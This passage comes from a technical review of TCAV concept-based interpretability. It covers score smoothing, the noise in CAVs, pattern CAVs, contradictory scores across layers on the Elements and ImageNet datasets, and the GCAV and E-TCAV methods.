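Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\Phi\big(\alpha\,S_{C,k,l}(x)\big).$$

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about 1/2. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. A very large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives 1/2 for every image.

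Sensitivities have different amounts of noise for different images, so they recommend a separate scale for each. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the CAV and $g$ is the gradient for image $x$, the noise in that image's sensitivity has standard deviation $\tau(x)=\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$. The vote becomes $\Phi(\kappa S(x)/\tau(x))$, with one of two values for $\kappa$:

- With $\kappa=1$, the vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, given the observed one and no prior preference for any value.
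- With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, a single CAV trained on all the examples gives the same score on average as splitting those examples into $s$ runs and averaging. The variance is never larger, and for one image with a neutral concept it is about a third smaller.

For $\kappa=1$, if a sensitivity moves from 0.2 to −0.2 standard deviations between runs, the hard vote drops from 1 to 0, while the smooth vote drops from 0.58 to 0.42.

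Both results assume the normal model and a known covariance matrix, which an analyst has to estimate. Calibration also doesn't make a neutral concept's score converge as more random images are used. With $\kappa=1$, the vote for a truly neutral image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. This is a third of the hard vote's variance, but it stays the same for any number of random images because the scale sharpens as the noise shrinks. A fixed $\alpha$ would let the vote converge to 1/2, but the vote could then no longer be interpreted as a probability.

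The bird experiments used ten labelled attributes, ten species and three trained networks, with 250 fresh CAVs for each setting. The second choice of $\kappa$ gave the lowest variance and closely matched an average over five runs, while the ordinary score varied most. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly helps with weak concepts, whose ordinary scores can fall on either side of 0.5 by chance.

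### Many small runs or one large one

Wenkmann and Garreau give different advice for stabilizing CAVs and TCAV scores. For a stable CAV, which an analyst might need to remove a bias from a model, they recommend using the difference of means and putting as many random images as possible into one run. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend many runs with a modest number of images each, because averaging $s$ independent scores divides their variance by $s$. When they split 2,000 random images among more runs, the variance of the average score fell. They add that the right numbers of runs and images have to be worked out again for each architecture and layer.

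Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice on scores. Splitting a fixed supply of images makes every CAV noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. Their formulas show the cost for a single image. Suppose $\sqrt N\mu/\sigma=2$ when one CAV uses all the images:

| Number of runs | Expected score, clear positive influence | Variance | Expected score, neutral concept | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
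| 1 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.030 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.013 |

Splitting works well for the neutral concept. For the concept with a clear influence, it moves the score far towards neutral, and with five runs it also increases the variance.

This pull can also create a gap between layers. Suppose a second layer has less noise, so that $\sqrt N\mu/\sigma=4$ there, and all images of the class behave alike. With one CAV per layer, the expected scores are 0.98 and 1.00. With twenty runs, they are 0.67 and 0.81 for the same network. Adding runs of the same small size would only make this gap more statistically significant. Analysts who compare layers should therefore state the number of images per run and repeat the comparison with more images per run, because a gap that closes as this number increases comes from noise in the CAVs.

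### Boundary examples and averages

A support vector machine places its boundary to leave the widest margin between the two groups, so the boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it. A difference-of-means CAV depends equally on every example in each group. Martin illustrated this with two clouds of points in a plane. Removing the most influential point turned the support vector machine's CAV considerably, but turned the difference-of-means CAV much less.

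He then measured the effect on real scores. He combined ten sets of 50 random images with ten training subsets of the striped images, which gave 100 scores for each method and layer:

| CAV method | Mixed6, mean | Mixed6, standard deviation | Mixed9, mean | Mixed9, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.054 | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 support vector machines | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.45 | 0.166 |
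| Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.56 | 0.085 |

Averaging 100 classifiers trained on the same images with different seeds removes most of the optimiser's noise, and it reduced the standard deviation by about 40% at layer mixed9. Using the difference of means roughly halved the remaining standard deviation. Most of the variation Martin saw came from the choice of random images. Scores from one random set were close together, but scores from another set looked like draws from a different distribution.

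For all three methods, the noise at the later layer was more than five times that at the earlier one, so an error estimate from one layer can't be used for another. The table covers only one concept and one class, so it doesn't show that later layers are noisier in general.

### When classifier weights point away from the concept

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that a CAV can be stable across repeated runs and still be a poor estimate of the concept's direction. TCAV needs the direction in which the activation moves when the concept appears. The CAV comes from the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two probe sets, and the classifier can do this better by cancelling unrelated variation, which they call a distractor.

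Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to a ruler plus the brightness of the photograph and one that responds to brightness alone. The best way to detect the ruler is to subtract the second from the first, so the classifier's weights, which form the CAV, are $(1,-1)$. But adding a ruler moves the activation along $(1,0)$. If the gradient of the melanoma output is $(0.2,\ 1)$, a small step in that direction raises the output at a rate of 0.2, while the CAV gives a concept sensitivity of −0.8. Repeating the test with fresh images would give the same wrong sign each time.

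Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label $t$ from the activation $a$, they predict each coordinate of the activation from the label:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}.$$

They call the result a pattern CAV. With two labels, it points in the same direction as the difference of means. E-TCAV uses the same construction under the name SignalCAV. In the example, the pattern CAV equals $(1,0)$ up to scale if the two probe sets have the same average brightness.

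Averaging removes a distractor only if it varies equally in both probe sets. A distractor that occurs together with the concept stays in the difference of means. If the ruler photographs are brighter by 1 on average, the difference of means becomes $(2,1)$. With a gradient of $(0.2,\ -1)$, the ruler's true effect is still 0.2, but the difference of means gives −0.6, and this time the classifier's weights get the sign right with 1.2. Schnoor and colleagues had this problem with their bird images. Attributes are more common in some species than in others, so a difference of means over all images could give considerably different scores from one balanced within each species.

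### Tests with a known direction

To measure how far CAVs diverge, Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in an ISIC collection, brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one class of a bone-age dataset, and generated artificial birds whose class depends on a single body part. The difference between an image's activations with and without the concept is the concept's true direction for that image.

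Pattern CAVs were significantly better aligned with this direction than classifier-based CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets. Support vector machines separated the probe images better, however. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing a CAV method, because the more accurate vectors were less well aligned. Rescaling the activations before training improved the classifiers' alignment, but it remained below that of the pattern CAVs.

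Pahde and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional linear model that did not depend on the concept at all. They rotated an unrelated source of noise and recomputed the concept sensitivity at each angle. The pattern CAV gave zero every time, but the sensitivity from the support vector machine changed with the angle. With the support vector machine, the noise alone determined whether the concept appeared to matter.

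In the test on full networks, one body part defines each class of artificial bird, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but classifier-based CAVs did not. Every method reached the maximum in ResNet18, which the affine degeneracy described earlier would explain if the CAVs came from the output of the last block. The distance is also the same for scores of 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the defining part has a positive influence. The alignment results are therefore stronger evidence than the bird scores.

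To remove a shortcut, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 to stop responding along a CAV for the timestamp, then put a timestamp on every test image. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern CAV, and to no more than 0.60 with any classifier's CAV. On clean images, the pattern CAV lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76.

Wenkmann and Garreau report that CAVs from different methods are very similar, but they had no known direction to compare them with. For TCAV, the tests support using the difference of means, as long as the probe sets are balanced for features that tend to occur with the concept. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights to decide whether an image contains a concept, which is the task in some concept bottleneck models.

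### When a gap between layers exceeds run-to-run error

Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of single-run scores at two layers. With $s$ independent runs at each, the standard error of the difference between the mean scores is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{s}}.$$

As a rule of thumb, a gap larger than two standard errors is unlikely to be run-to-run noise, though with ten runs or fewer the threshold should be somewhat higher. The standard deviations from Martin and the curves from Wenkmann and Garreau, taken at 50 random examples, give these minimum gaps:

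| Layers compared | CAV method | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 and layer3 | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| BERT, encoder layers 2 and 4 | Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Inception V3, mixed6 and mixed9 | One support vector machine | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Inception V3, mixed6 and mixed9 | Difference of means | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

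With the support vector machine, the score for stripes and zebras falls from 0.83 at mixed6 to 0.48 at mixed9, a gap of 0.35. A single run at each layer could not establish this gap. The 100 scores per layer came from only ten random sets, so it is safer to count them as ten runs. The standard error of the gap is then 0.09, about a quarter of the gap itself. With the difference of means, the gap is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.03, so the layers differ under both methods. Neither method gives a score at mixed9 that is clearly different from 0.5. The evidence therefore supports a positive influence at mixed6 and no consistent influence at mixed9, which is a weaker finding than a change from positive to negative influence.

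Analysts can compare two layers' scores more precisely by using the same random images at both layers in each run and testing the run-by-run differences. If the two scores tend to rise and fall together, part of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, this method needs half as many runs to reach the same precision as using independent random images at each layer.

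Skin images can produce a larger spread than these examples, and retraining the classifier adds variation that repeating the test with new random images does not measure. If the ruler's score at the later layer is degenerate, its standard deviation between runs can reach about 0.5. With the 30 CAVs that Nicolson and colleagues use, that layer alone could contribute a standard error of 0.09, so a gap of less than about 0.18 could be noise. Even if the gap is reliable, the two scores contradict each other only if they lie on opposite sides of their null scores, each by more than its own error. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, can differ reliably while both indicate a positive influence.

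## Layer comparisons on synthetic and natural images

Nicolson and colleagues tested how often trained networks give contradictory scores. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Elements, a synthetic dataset they built so that they would know which concepts define each class.

### A dataset with a known rule

An Elements image is 256 pixels wide and contains four coloured shapes. In the standard version, each is a square, circle, triangle, plus or cross in one of six colours, with a solid, spotted or striped texture. Size, brightness and position also vary. Every combination of two or three concepts is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to many classes. A single shape must have all of a class's properties, so a striped circle beside a solid triangle does not put the image in the class "striped triangles". A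 simpler version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which makes 10 concepts and 69 classes.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers until it classified more than 99.99% of the training examples correctly. They argue that such an accurate network must use the concepts as the rule prescribes, because it has to distinguish every combination of them. This argument is convincing when colour, shape and texture vary independently, but less so when two concepts tend to occur together, because a network can then use one as a clue to the other and still be accurate.

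For ImageNet, the researchers used a pretrained ResNet-50 and took most of the concept images from Broden, a collection of labelled textures and objects. They left out the degenerate last layers of both networks. They also left out the small network's second layer because its CAVs for shapes and textures were less accurate, although colours were easy to separate at every layer.

### How far apart the CAVs are

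The consistency error is the distance, at the later layer, between the results of adding the concept at each of the two layers. Since the size of this distance means little by itself, Nicolson and colleagues replaced the later CAV with other vectors for comparison. For "striped" near the end of ResNet-50, they found:

| Vector at the later layer | How they obtained it | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
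| Optimised | Gradient descent on the error itself | Lowest, but not zero |
| Concept CAV | Ordinary training on striped and random images | Higher than optimised |
| Projected | The earlier CAV, fed through the layers in between | Not zero |
| Random CAV | Training on two sets of random images | Higher than the concept CAV |
| Random direction | Random coordinates | A second rough upper limit |

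The optimised vector shows how much of the error is unavoidable. In the earlier ReLU example, the same push raised the neuron's output by 2, 1 and 0 for three images. The best single value for the later layer is 1, which leaves an average error of two-thirds. A later CAV of 2 would give an average error of 1, two-thirds of it because the network responds differently to different images and one-third because the CAV is a poor fit. ResNet-50 had both problems, since the optimised error was above zero and the concept CAV's error was higher still.

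The two pushes could also differ just because one is too long. Nicolson and colleagues checked this by keeping the push in the earlier layer at 1% of the average activation length and varying the push in the later layer from 0 to 2%. The best length reduced the error only slightly.

The result for the projected vector is harder to interpret. Its error would be zero if the layers in between preserved vector addition. If those layers instead multiply by a matrix $M$ and add a constant $b$, consistent CAVs still exist, with $v_2=Mv_1$, but the projected vector is $Mv_1+b$ and has a non-zero error. So this comparison tests a stricter property than layer consistency.

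The concept CAVs did better than the random ones, so CAVs for "striped" at two layers have something in common. But raw errors are not comparable between layers. The error for "striped" fell from layer 3.0 to layer 3.5 and rose again at layer 4.0, but the layers ranked in roughly the same order for every kind of vector, including random ones, so the pattern depends more on the network than on the concept.

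### Contradictory scores in both datasets

In the standard version of Elements, Nicolson and colleagues tested shape concepts for the class "solid red squares". The score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at the fourth convolutional layer and a negative one at the fifth. CAV accuracy for shapes was above 93% at each layer they tested, so low accuracy was not a reason to discard either score.

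They conclude that it is difficult to say how the class responds to crosses. But the rule for the class is known, and no cross is a square, so a cross should count against the class or make no difference. The positive score is therefore misleading if an analyst takes it to mean that the network treats crosses as evidence for solid red squares. An analyst who knew only the scores could not have told which layer's score to trust.

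The ImageNet example shows a different kind of disagreement between layers. For the classes "tiger" and "leopard", the score for "striped" was clearly positive at layer 4.1, the second-last block of ResNet-50. Earlier layers gave no evidence that either class was sensitive to stripes, even though CAV accuracy was above 96% at all of them. Whether an analyst reported that stripes influenced these classes would therefore have depended on the layer they used.

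The late score matches what people know about tigers, but leopards have spots rather than stripes. The CAV at layer 4.1 may encode patterned fur in general, or something else that striped textures share with big cats. ImageNet has no known rule that could show which explanation is correct.

*GCAV* (2025) reports similar fluctuations in GoogLeNet for the classes "zebra", "spider web" and "honeycomb". At layer mixed4e, every concept scored high for "zebra". These scores are weak evidence about any single concept, because random CAVs might also score high at that layer. Comparing each score with the null score at the same layer would show whether they do.

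### How often the layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues summarise each pair of concept and class with a *layer consistency score*. It depends on the share $p$ of layers whose TCAV score is above the null score:

$$S_{\text{consistent}}=\lvert 2(p-0.5)\rvert .$$

If four of five layers are above the null score, $p$ is 0.8 and the layer consistency score is 0.6. The consistency score is also 0.6 if four of five are below. It is 1 when all layers are on the same side and 0 when they split evenly. Despite its name, the score measures agreement between layers, not the exact equality in the layer-consistency theorem.

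| | Elements, simple version | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes | 10 and 69 | 16 and 6 |
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The means imply that, for an average pair, about 92% of layers in Elements and 93% in ImageNet were on the majority side. This agreement is far better than chance, since the mean layer consistency score would be 0.27 if a coin toss decided the side at each of eight layers. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes another way to audit concepts, says that adjacent layers often generate inconsistent scores. "Often" is too strong for these two networks, but one in seven pairs still split substantially, which is a serious problem for an auditor who examines one concept at one layer.

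The layer consistency score can also miss disagreements that matter. The ImageNet results cover eight blocks, six in the third stage of ResNet-50 and two in the fourth. If a concept's influence reversed only at layer 4.1, the layer an analyst who prefers late layers would choose, the score would be 0.75 and the pair would not be among the 14%.

Nicolson and colleagues describe the measure as the agreement between *significant* scores, although their formula doesn't include significance. Their counts suggest they did drop some layers. With all eight layers included, a layer consistency score below 0.2 would have to be exactly 0, but they report seven pairs below 0.2 and only two at 0. Dropping layers can hide a disagreement like the one for tigers. If "striped" is significant only at layer 4.1, the layer consistency score is 1 because there is no other layer to compare. Dropping layers also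 makes the two datasets hard to compare, because chance agreement is higher when fewer layers remain. With two layers, coin tosses would give a mean score of 0.5.

The ImageNet sample covers only six of the thousand classes that the network can predict: zebra, leopard, tiger, car wheel, acoustic guitar and academic gown. The 16 concepts ranged from "striped" and "polka" to "waterfall" and "snow", so many of the pairs have no obvious connection. Treating the 96 pairs as independent gives the 14% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%, but the true uncertainty is greater because every concept appears with all six classes and all the scores come from one network. Nicolson and colleagues also show contradictory scores for car wheels, docks, sidewalks and lionfish, but they picked those classes as examples, so the scores don't help estimate the rate.

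### Red triangles

Agreement between layers would be reassuring if it showed that a score was right. To examine how related concepts affect scores, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements that differ only in how "red" and "triangle" occur together:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In the second, triangles can have any colour, but only triangles can be red.
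- In the third, every triangle is red and every red shape is a triangle.

The CAVs were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so the CAV labelled "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

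They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose label doesn't depend on colour. Only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers with the first version, but "red" did too with the second. An analyst who used agreement between layers as a check would have accepted "red" as a reliable influence.

Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score to entanglement. Because the network correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles, they infer that it probably doesn't use "red" for this class. The network can recognise the class without red, since triangles came in other colours too, but red could still raise the output as an additional clue. In this version, any red shape is certain to be a triangle, so a network that used this fact would still make no mistakes on the test images. A more direct test would be to paint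 a striped square red and measure the change in the output.

When a colour always appears with the same shape, high scores at several layers don't show which of the two the network responds to. The scores at every layer are computed from the same probe and class images, so a correlation in those images can bias them all in the same direction. Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating CAVs at several layers, which is a good way to find contradictions between layers. Detecting entangled concepts needs a separate check, such as comparing the CAVs of concepts that should be unrelated.

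### Where the concept appears in the image

A CAV can also encode a location that isn't part of its label. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with a vector of numbers at each one, and a CAV has the same layout. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the CAV's vector at each position and call these lengths *spatial norms*. The gradient at a position contributes almost nothing to the concept sensitivity when the spatial norm there is close to zero.

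When the probe images had red shapes only on the left, the CAVs had high spatial norms on the left and low ones on the right. When the concept had no preferred location in the probe images, the norms were even on average, but individual CAVs for "striped" at layer 4.1 had higher norms at different positions, depending on the random images in the negative set.

A concept's location in the image also affected its TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "striped left" and "triangle left" had high TCAV scores, while "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from the null score. These results match the class definition, so a CAV with a deliberate location can be useful. On ImageNet, they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the probe images, and for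 some classes one version of a concept scored above the null score and the other below it. A vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers after its initial step, showed much less variation with location than a ResNet-50.

Average pooling can also make layers disagree. A CAV just before pooling can separate stripes on the left from stripes on the right by position alone. Pooling removes the spatial grid, so a CAV after it can make that distinction only if the network has already encoded location in some other way. The same probe images can therefore produce a CAV for "stripes on the left" at one layer and a CAV for "stripes" at the next.

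### A defect of the method or a real difference between layers

Disagreement between layers may be a defect of the method, or it may accurately reflect that the layers encode different aspects of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They started from random noise and adjusted the image to maximise the dot product between its activation and a CAV. For "car", the images from earlier layers contained box-like objects that were not recognisable as cars, while those from later layers contained whole sections of cars. If the earlier CAV encodes boxes and the later one encodes cars, their scores measure different things and need not match.

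*Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) treats the choice of a single layer as an unnecessary trade-off between low-level and high-level concepts, and proposes a method that combines several layers. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) compares layers to locate where a network learns a concept. Its concept attributions, averaged over 200 images, were substantially larger in layers closer to the output.

This explanation fits gradual changes best. Stripes may matter for "tiger" only at layer 4.1 because the network has by then combined them with other features of the animal. The explanation is harder to apply to "cross", whose influence changed from positive to negative between neighbouring layers. Perhaps the earlier CAV encodes straight edges, which squares also have, but that is a guess. The visualisations are also only qualitative, since a person has to interpret them.

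There is good evidence that the method causes some of the disagreement between layers. Aslam and colleagues found that agreement depends largely on the classifier used to compute the CAV. Changing the classifier doesn't change the network, so any disagreement that disappears with the change can't have been a fact about the network. Rescaling a layer can also reverse a score, as the calculation with two neurons showed.

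Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that vary by case. An analyst can begin to separate them by refitting the CAVs with a different method and new probe images. If a disagreement remains after this, it is more likely to reflect the network. Even then, the analyst has to find out what each CAV encodes before using its score. If the ruler CAV encodes straight lines at one layer and a whole ruler at the next, both scores may be accurate, but labelling both "ruler" is a mistake.

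### Faithfulness of automatically discovered concepts

So far, the comparisons concern concepts that a person chose. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically. They define an explanation as faithful if somebody could use it to reproduce the network's outputs. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its stated importance for a class and adds up the results:

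$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}(x),$$

where $c_{i,k}(x)$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$ in image $x$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja then compare these sums with the network's real outputs across all classes. One version of the error compares probabilities and runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 1, for predictions with no overlap.

The measure was checked on explanations of known quality. An explanation copied from the network's own final weights had an error of 0. Replacing its importance values with random numbers raised the error to 0.862, and randomizing the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. An older measure from a method called ICE still gave a perfect result for the random importance values because it does not use them.

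The seven methods did poorly. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class, their errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, had the lowest error. CRAFT gave the same top class as the network for 90.6% of images, but its error was 0.878. Its ranking of all the classes had a correlation of only 0.068 with the network's, so it had large errors on the other classes even though it usually agreed on the top one.

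SURF is a demanding test because most of the methods find the concepts for a class using images of that class alone, while SURF also applies them to images of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja identify this mismatch as one cause of the errors. An explanation could therefore fail the test and still describe reasonably well why the network classifies a particular picture as a piano.

The results may depend on the layer, but Kumar and Ahuja tested only the final linear layer, where a weighted sum can reproduce the outputs exactly. They state that SURF, in its present form, does not apply to intermediate layers. Testing at the final layer may have put ICE at a disadvantage. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, ICE takes its importance values from TCAV. If those values are ordinary TCAV scores, affine degeneracy would make each one either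 0 or 1 at this layer.

The results also varied between networks, with the sparse autoencoder's error at 0.226 on Inception V3 but 0.567 on VGG11, an older network. Poor faithfulness at the final layer shows that a set of discovered concepts can describe a network inaccurately even where the remaining computation is linear and there is no later layer whose results could conflict with that description. This does not mean that TCAV scores for a hand-labelled concept are wrong, since TCAV is not designed to reproduce the network's outputs.

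## Methods meant to remove the dependence on the layer

To avoid conflicting scores at different layers, an auditor could merge the layers into one answer or decide in advance which layer to use. The global concept activation vector (GCAV) method merges the CAVs from many layers. E-TCAV uses the penultimate layer in place of the layers just before it. Other methods represent concepts differently, which changes what the choice of layer affects or when someone has to make it.

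### How GCAV merges the layers

He, Sinha and colleagues presented *GCAV* at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025. They start with ordinary CAVs, using 50 images per concept and ten different sets of 50 random photographs. They then train three components, one after another:

1. **Compression.** CAVs from different layers have different lengths, so nobody can compare them directly. Each layer gets its own autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a CAV and a decoder that rebuilds it. The encoder's output has 4,096 numbers for two of the networks and 2,048 for the third.
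2. **Alignment.** Another network adjusts the compressed CAVs by contrastive learning. Its training rewards similarity between CAVs for the same concept at different layers and penalises similarity to CAVs trained on two sets of random images.
3. **Fusion.** An attention module, which learns how strongly the layers' CAVs should influence one another, processes the aligned CAVs and averages them into one global CAV.

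Each layer's decoder then turns the global CAV back into a vector of the right length for that layer. The analyst uses this vector in the usual TCAV formula, which still gives one score per layer, but the scores are meant to be similar.

The fusion module's training loss has two terms. Up to a common factor, it is

$$\mathcal L=3\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L)+\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(1-\cos(\tilde v_l,\,v'_l)\big),$$

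where $s_l$ is the TCAV score at layer $l$, $\tilde v_l$ is the decoded global CAV, and $v'_l$ is the decoded CAV that the layer had before fusion. The first term penalises differences between the layers' scores. The second keeps the global CAV close to what each layer started with.

Computing $s_l$ requires images of the class under study, so the global CAV depends on that class, whereas an ordinary CAV depends only on the probe images. For example, a global CAV for "striped" that is fused using zebra images is partly fitted to the zebra scores it will later be used to measure.

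### What produces the lower variance

He and colleagues tested three concepts for each of the classes "spider web", "zebra" and "honeycomb" in three networks trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases:

| Network | Average of nine pairs, TCAV | Average of nine pairs, GCAV | "Dotted" for "zebra", TCAV | "Dotted" for "zebra", GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
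| GoogLeNet | 0.168 | 0.053 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.108 | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

The paper also reports a range ratio, but some of its values exceed 1, which is impossible under the formula given, so the standard deviation is the safer measure. The improvement was sometimes smaller when the concepts were whole objects with 500 images each. For example, the standard deviation for the concept "bird" and the class "robin" fell from 0.132 to 0.102.

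These reductions are weak evidence for the method because the fusion loss directly penalises variance between layers. The paper's own variations on "striped" for "zebra" in GoogLeNet show how much depends on that penalty:

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV, variance term weighted 3 to 1 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GCAV, terms weighted equally | 0.841 | 0.172 |
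| GCAV, variance term weighted 1 to 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| GCAV without alignment | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| GCAV without fusion | 0.672 | 0.220 |

With equal weights, almost all of the improvement disappears. Without the fusion step, the scores vary more than ordinary TCAV scores, so compressing and aligning the CAVs does not by itself make the scores consistent across layers.

The settings also change the score. When He and colleagues changed the weights in the alignment stage, the mean score fell as low as 0.510. An analyst would read 0.510 as no consistent influence and 0.841 as a strong positive influence, although the network and the concept are the same.

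### Whether the stabilised score is right

The variance term is zero whenever all layers have the same score, whatever that score is. When He and colleagues removed the terms that preserve the original CAVs, the scores converged to about 0.5 at every layer, which made them stable but uninformative about stripes.

Sometimes a concept's scores at different layers can match only if the concept has no effect on the output. In the earlier two-layer example, where the output is $|x-y|$, a vector at layer 1 can score only 0, 0.4 or 0.6, and a vector at layer 2 can score only 0 or 1. The scores can match only at 0, and a vector at layer 1 scores 0 only if it changes $x$ and $y$ equally, which leaves the output unchanged. Minimising the variance alone would therefore replace the concept with a direction that has no effect on the output.

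A similar problem may affect GoogLeNet, because the tested layers include mixed5b, its last block before average pooling and the final linear map. If the sensitivities are derivatives of the logit, as the paper's formula states, a single CAV at mixed5b can score only 0 or 1 because of affine degeneracy. The "dotted" scores average 0.373 across layers and hardly vary, so the mean at mixed5b must be close to that. This mean would come from about four runs in which every zebra photograph counted as positive and six in which none did, but averaging would make it look like a steady, mildly negative influence.

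He and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the merged CAVs are better. The first is that the method lowers the scores of concepts that should not matter. They list "dotted" and "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, and in GoogLeNet both end up well below "striped". The other networks don't follow this pattern:

| Network and class | Relevant concept, before and after | Other concept, before and after |
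|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, zebra | striped, 0.783 to 0.699 | zigzagged, 0.647 to 0.503 |
| ResNet50V2, zebra | striped, 0.593 to 0.597 | zigzagged, 0.578 to 0.597 |
| MobileNetV2, zebra | striped, 0.601 to 0.600 | zigzagged, 0.618 to 0.628 |
| MobileNetV2, honeycomb | honeycombed, 0.572 to 0.511 | stratified, 0.474 to 0.508 |

In MobileNetV2, zigzags have a slightly higher merged importance score than stripes for the zebra class, and honeycomb patterns score barely higher than layered ones for the honeycomb class. The alignment stage may contribute to this, because it contrasts each concept only with random CAVs and nothing in it separates "striped" from "zigzagged".

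The second kind of evidence is heat maps showing where a concept appears in an image. In three examples, the maps from the merged CAVs are more concentrated on the relevant pattern, such as the zebra's body. This is a judgement by eye, and a vector that locates stripes correctly can still give the wrong sign for their effect on the class.

The third is an attack on the probe images. He et al. altered the "dotted" images so that their activations at layer mixed5a resembled those of striped images. The ordinary score for "zebra" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over layers, the increases were 0.29 and 0.16. The result is useful to an auditor worried about tampering, but it comes from one concept in one network. If the training pulls scores towards a constant, they would also change less under attack, whether or not they were accurate.

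A stronger test would use a dataset such as Elements, where the class rule is known and ordinary scores from different layers conflict, and check whether the merged score matches that rule. It would also run random CAVs through the whole procedure to obtain a null score. The GCAV paper includes neither test, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. GCAV averages over the differences between layers, but its results also depend on the weights in its training loss.

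### E-TCAV and the penultimate layer

E-TCAV, a method from Aslam and colleagues, computes CAVs with SignalCAV. When the layer of interest is among the network's last five, it uses the score at the penultimate layer instead. In tests on photographs of faces, replacing the gradients with a single dot product reduced the running time by 13% to 32%, depending on the layer and the network.

The proxy is useful only if the layers it replaces would have given similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure this with an agreement score. For a given threshold, two layers agree about a concept if both TCAV scores are above the threshold or neither is. The layers disagree only at thresholds between the two scores, so averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

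$$\bar A(l,l_p)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big(1-\big|\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l}-\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l_p}\big|\Big),$$

where $l_p$ is the penultimate layer and $\mathcal C$ is the set of concepts. This is one minus the mean absolute difference between the scores. It treats a pair of scores such as 0.9 and 0.7 the same as 0.6 and 0.4, although only the second pair lies on both sides of 0.5.

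A simple baseline is to ignore the network and report 0.5 for every concept. No true score is more than 0.5 away from that guess, so its agreement is always at least 0.5. A proxy with agreement below 0.5 is therefore worse than the baseline.

The tests cover three image networks (Inception V3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and the language model RoBERTa. The five datasets are:

- CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with concepts such as neckties and moustaches for classifiers of hair colour and gender.
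- SCDB, a synthetic dataset inspired by skin lesions, in which large shapes contain smaller ones. It has ten concepts and two classes.
- ISIC photographs for the melanoma class, with eight concepts from Derm7pt.
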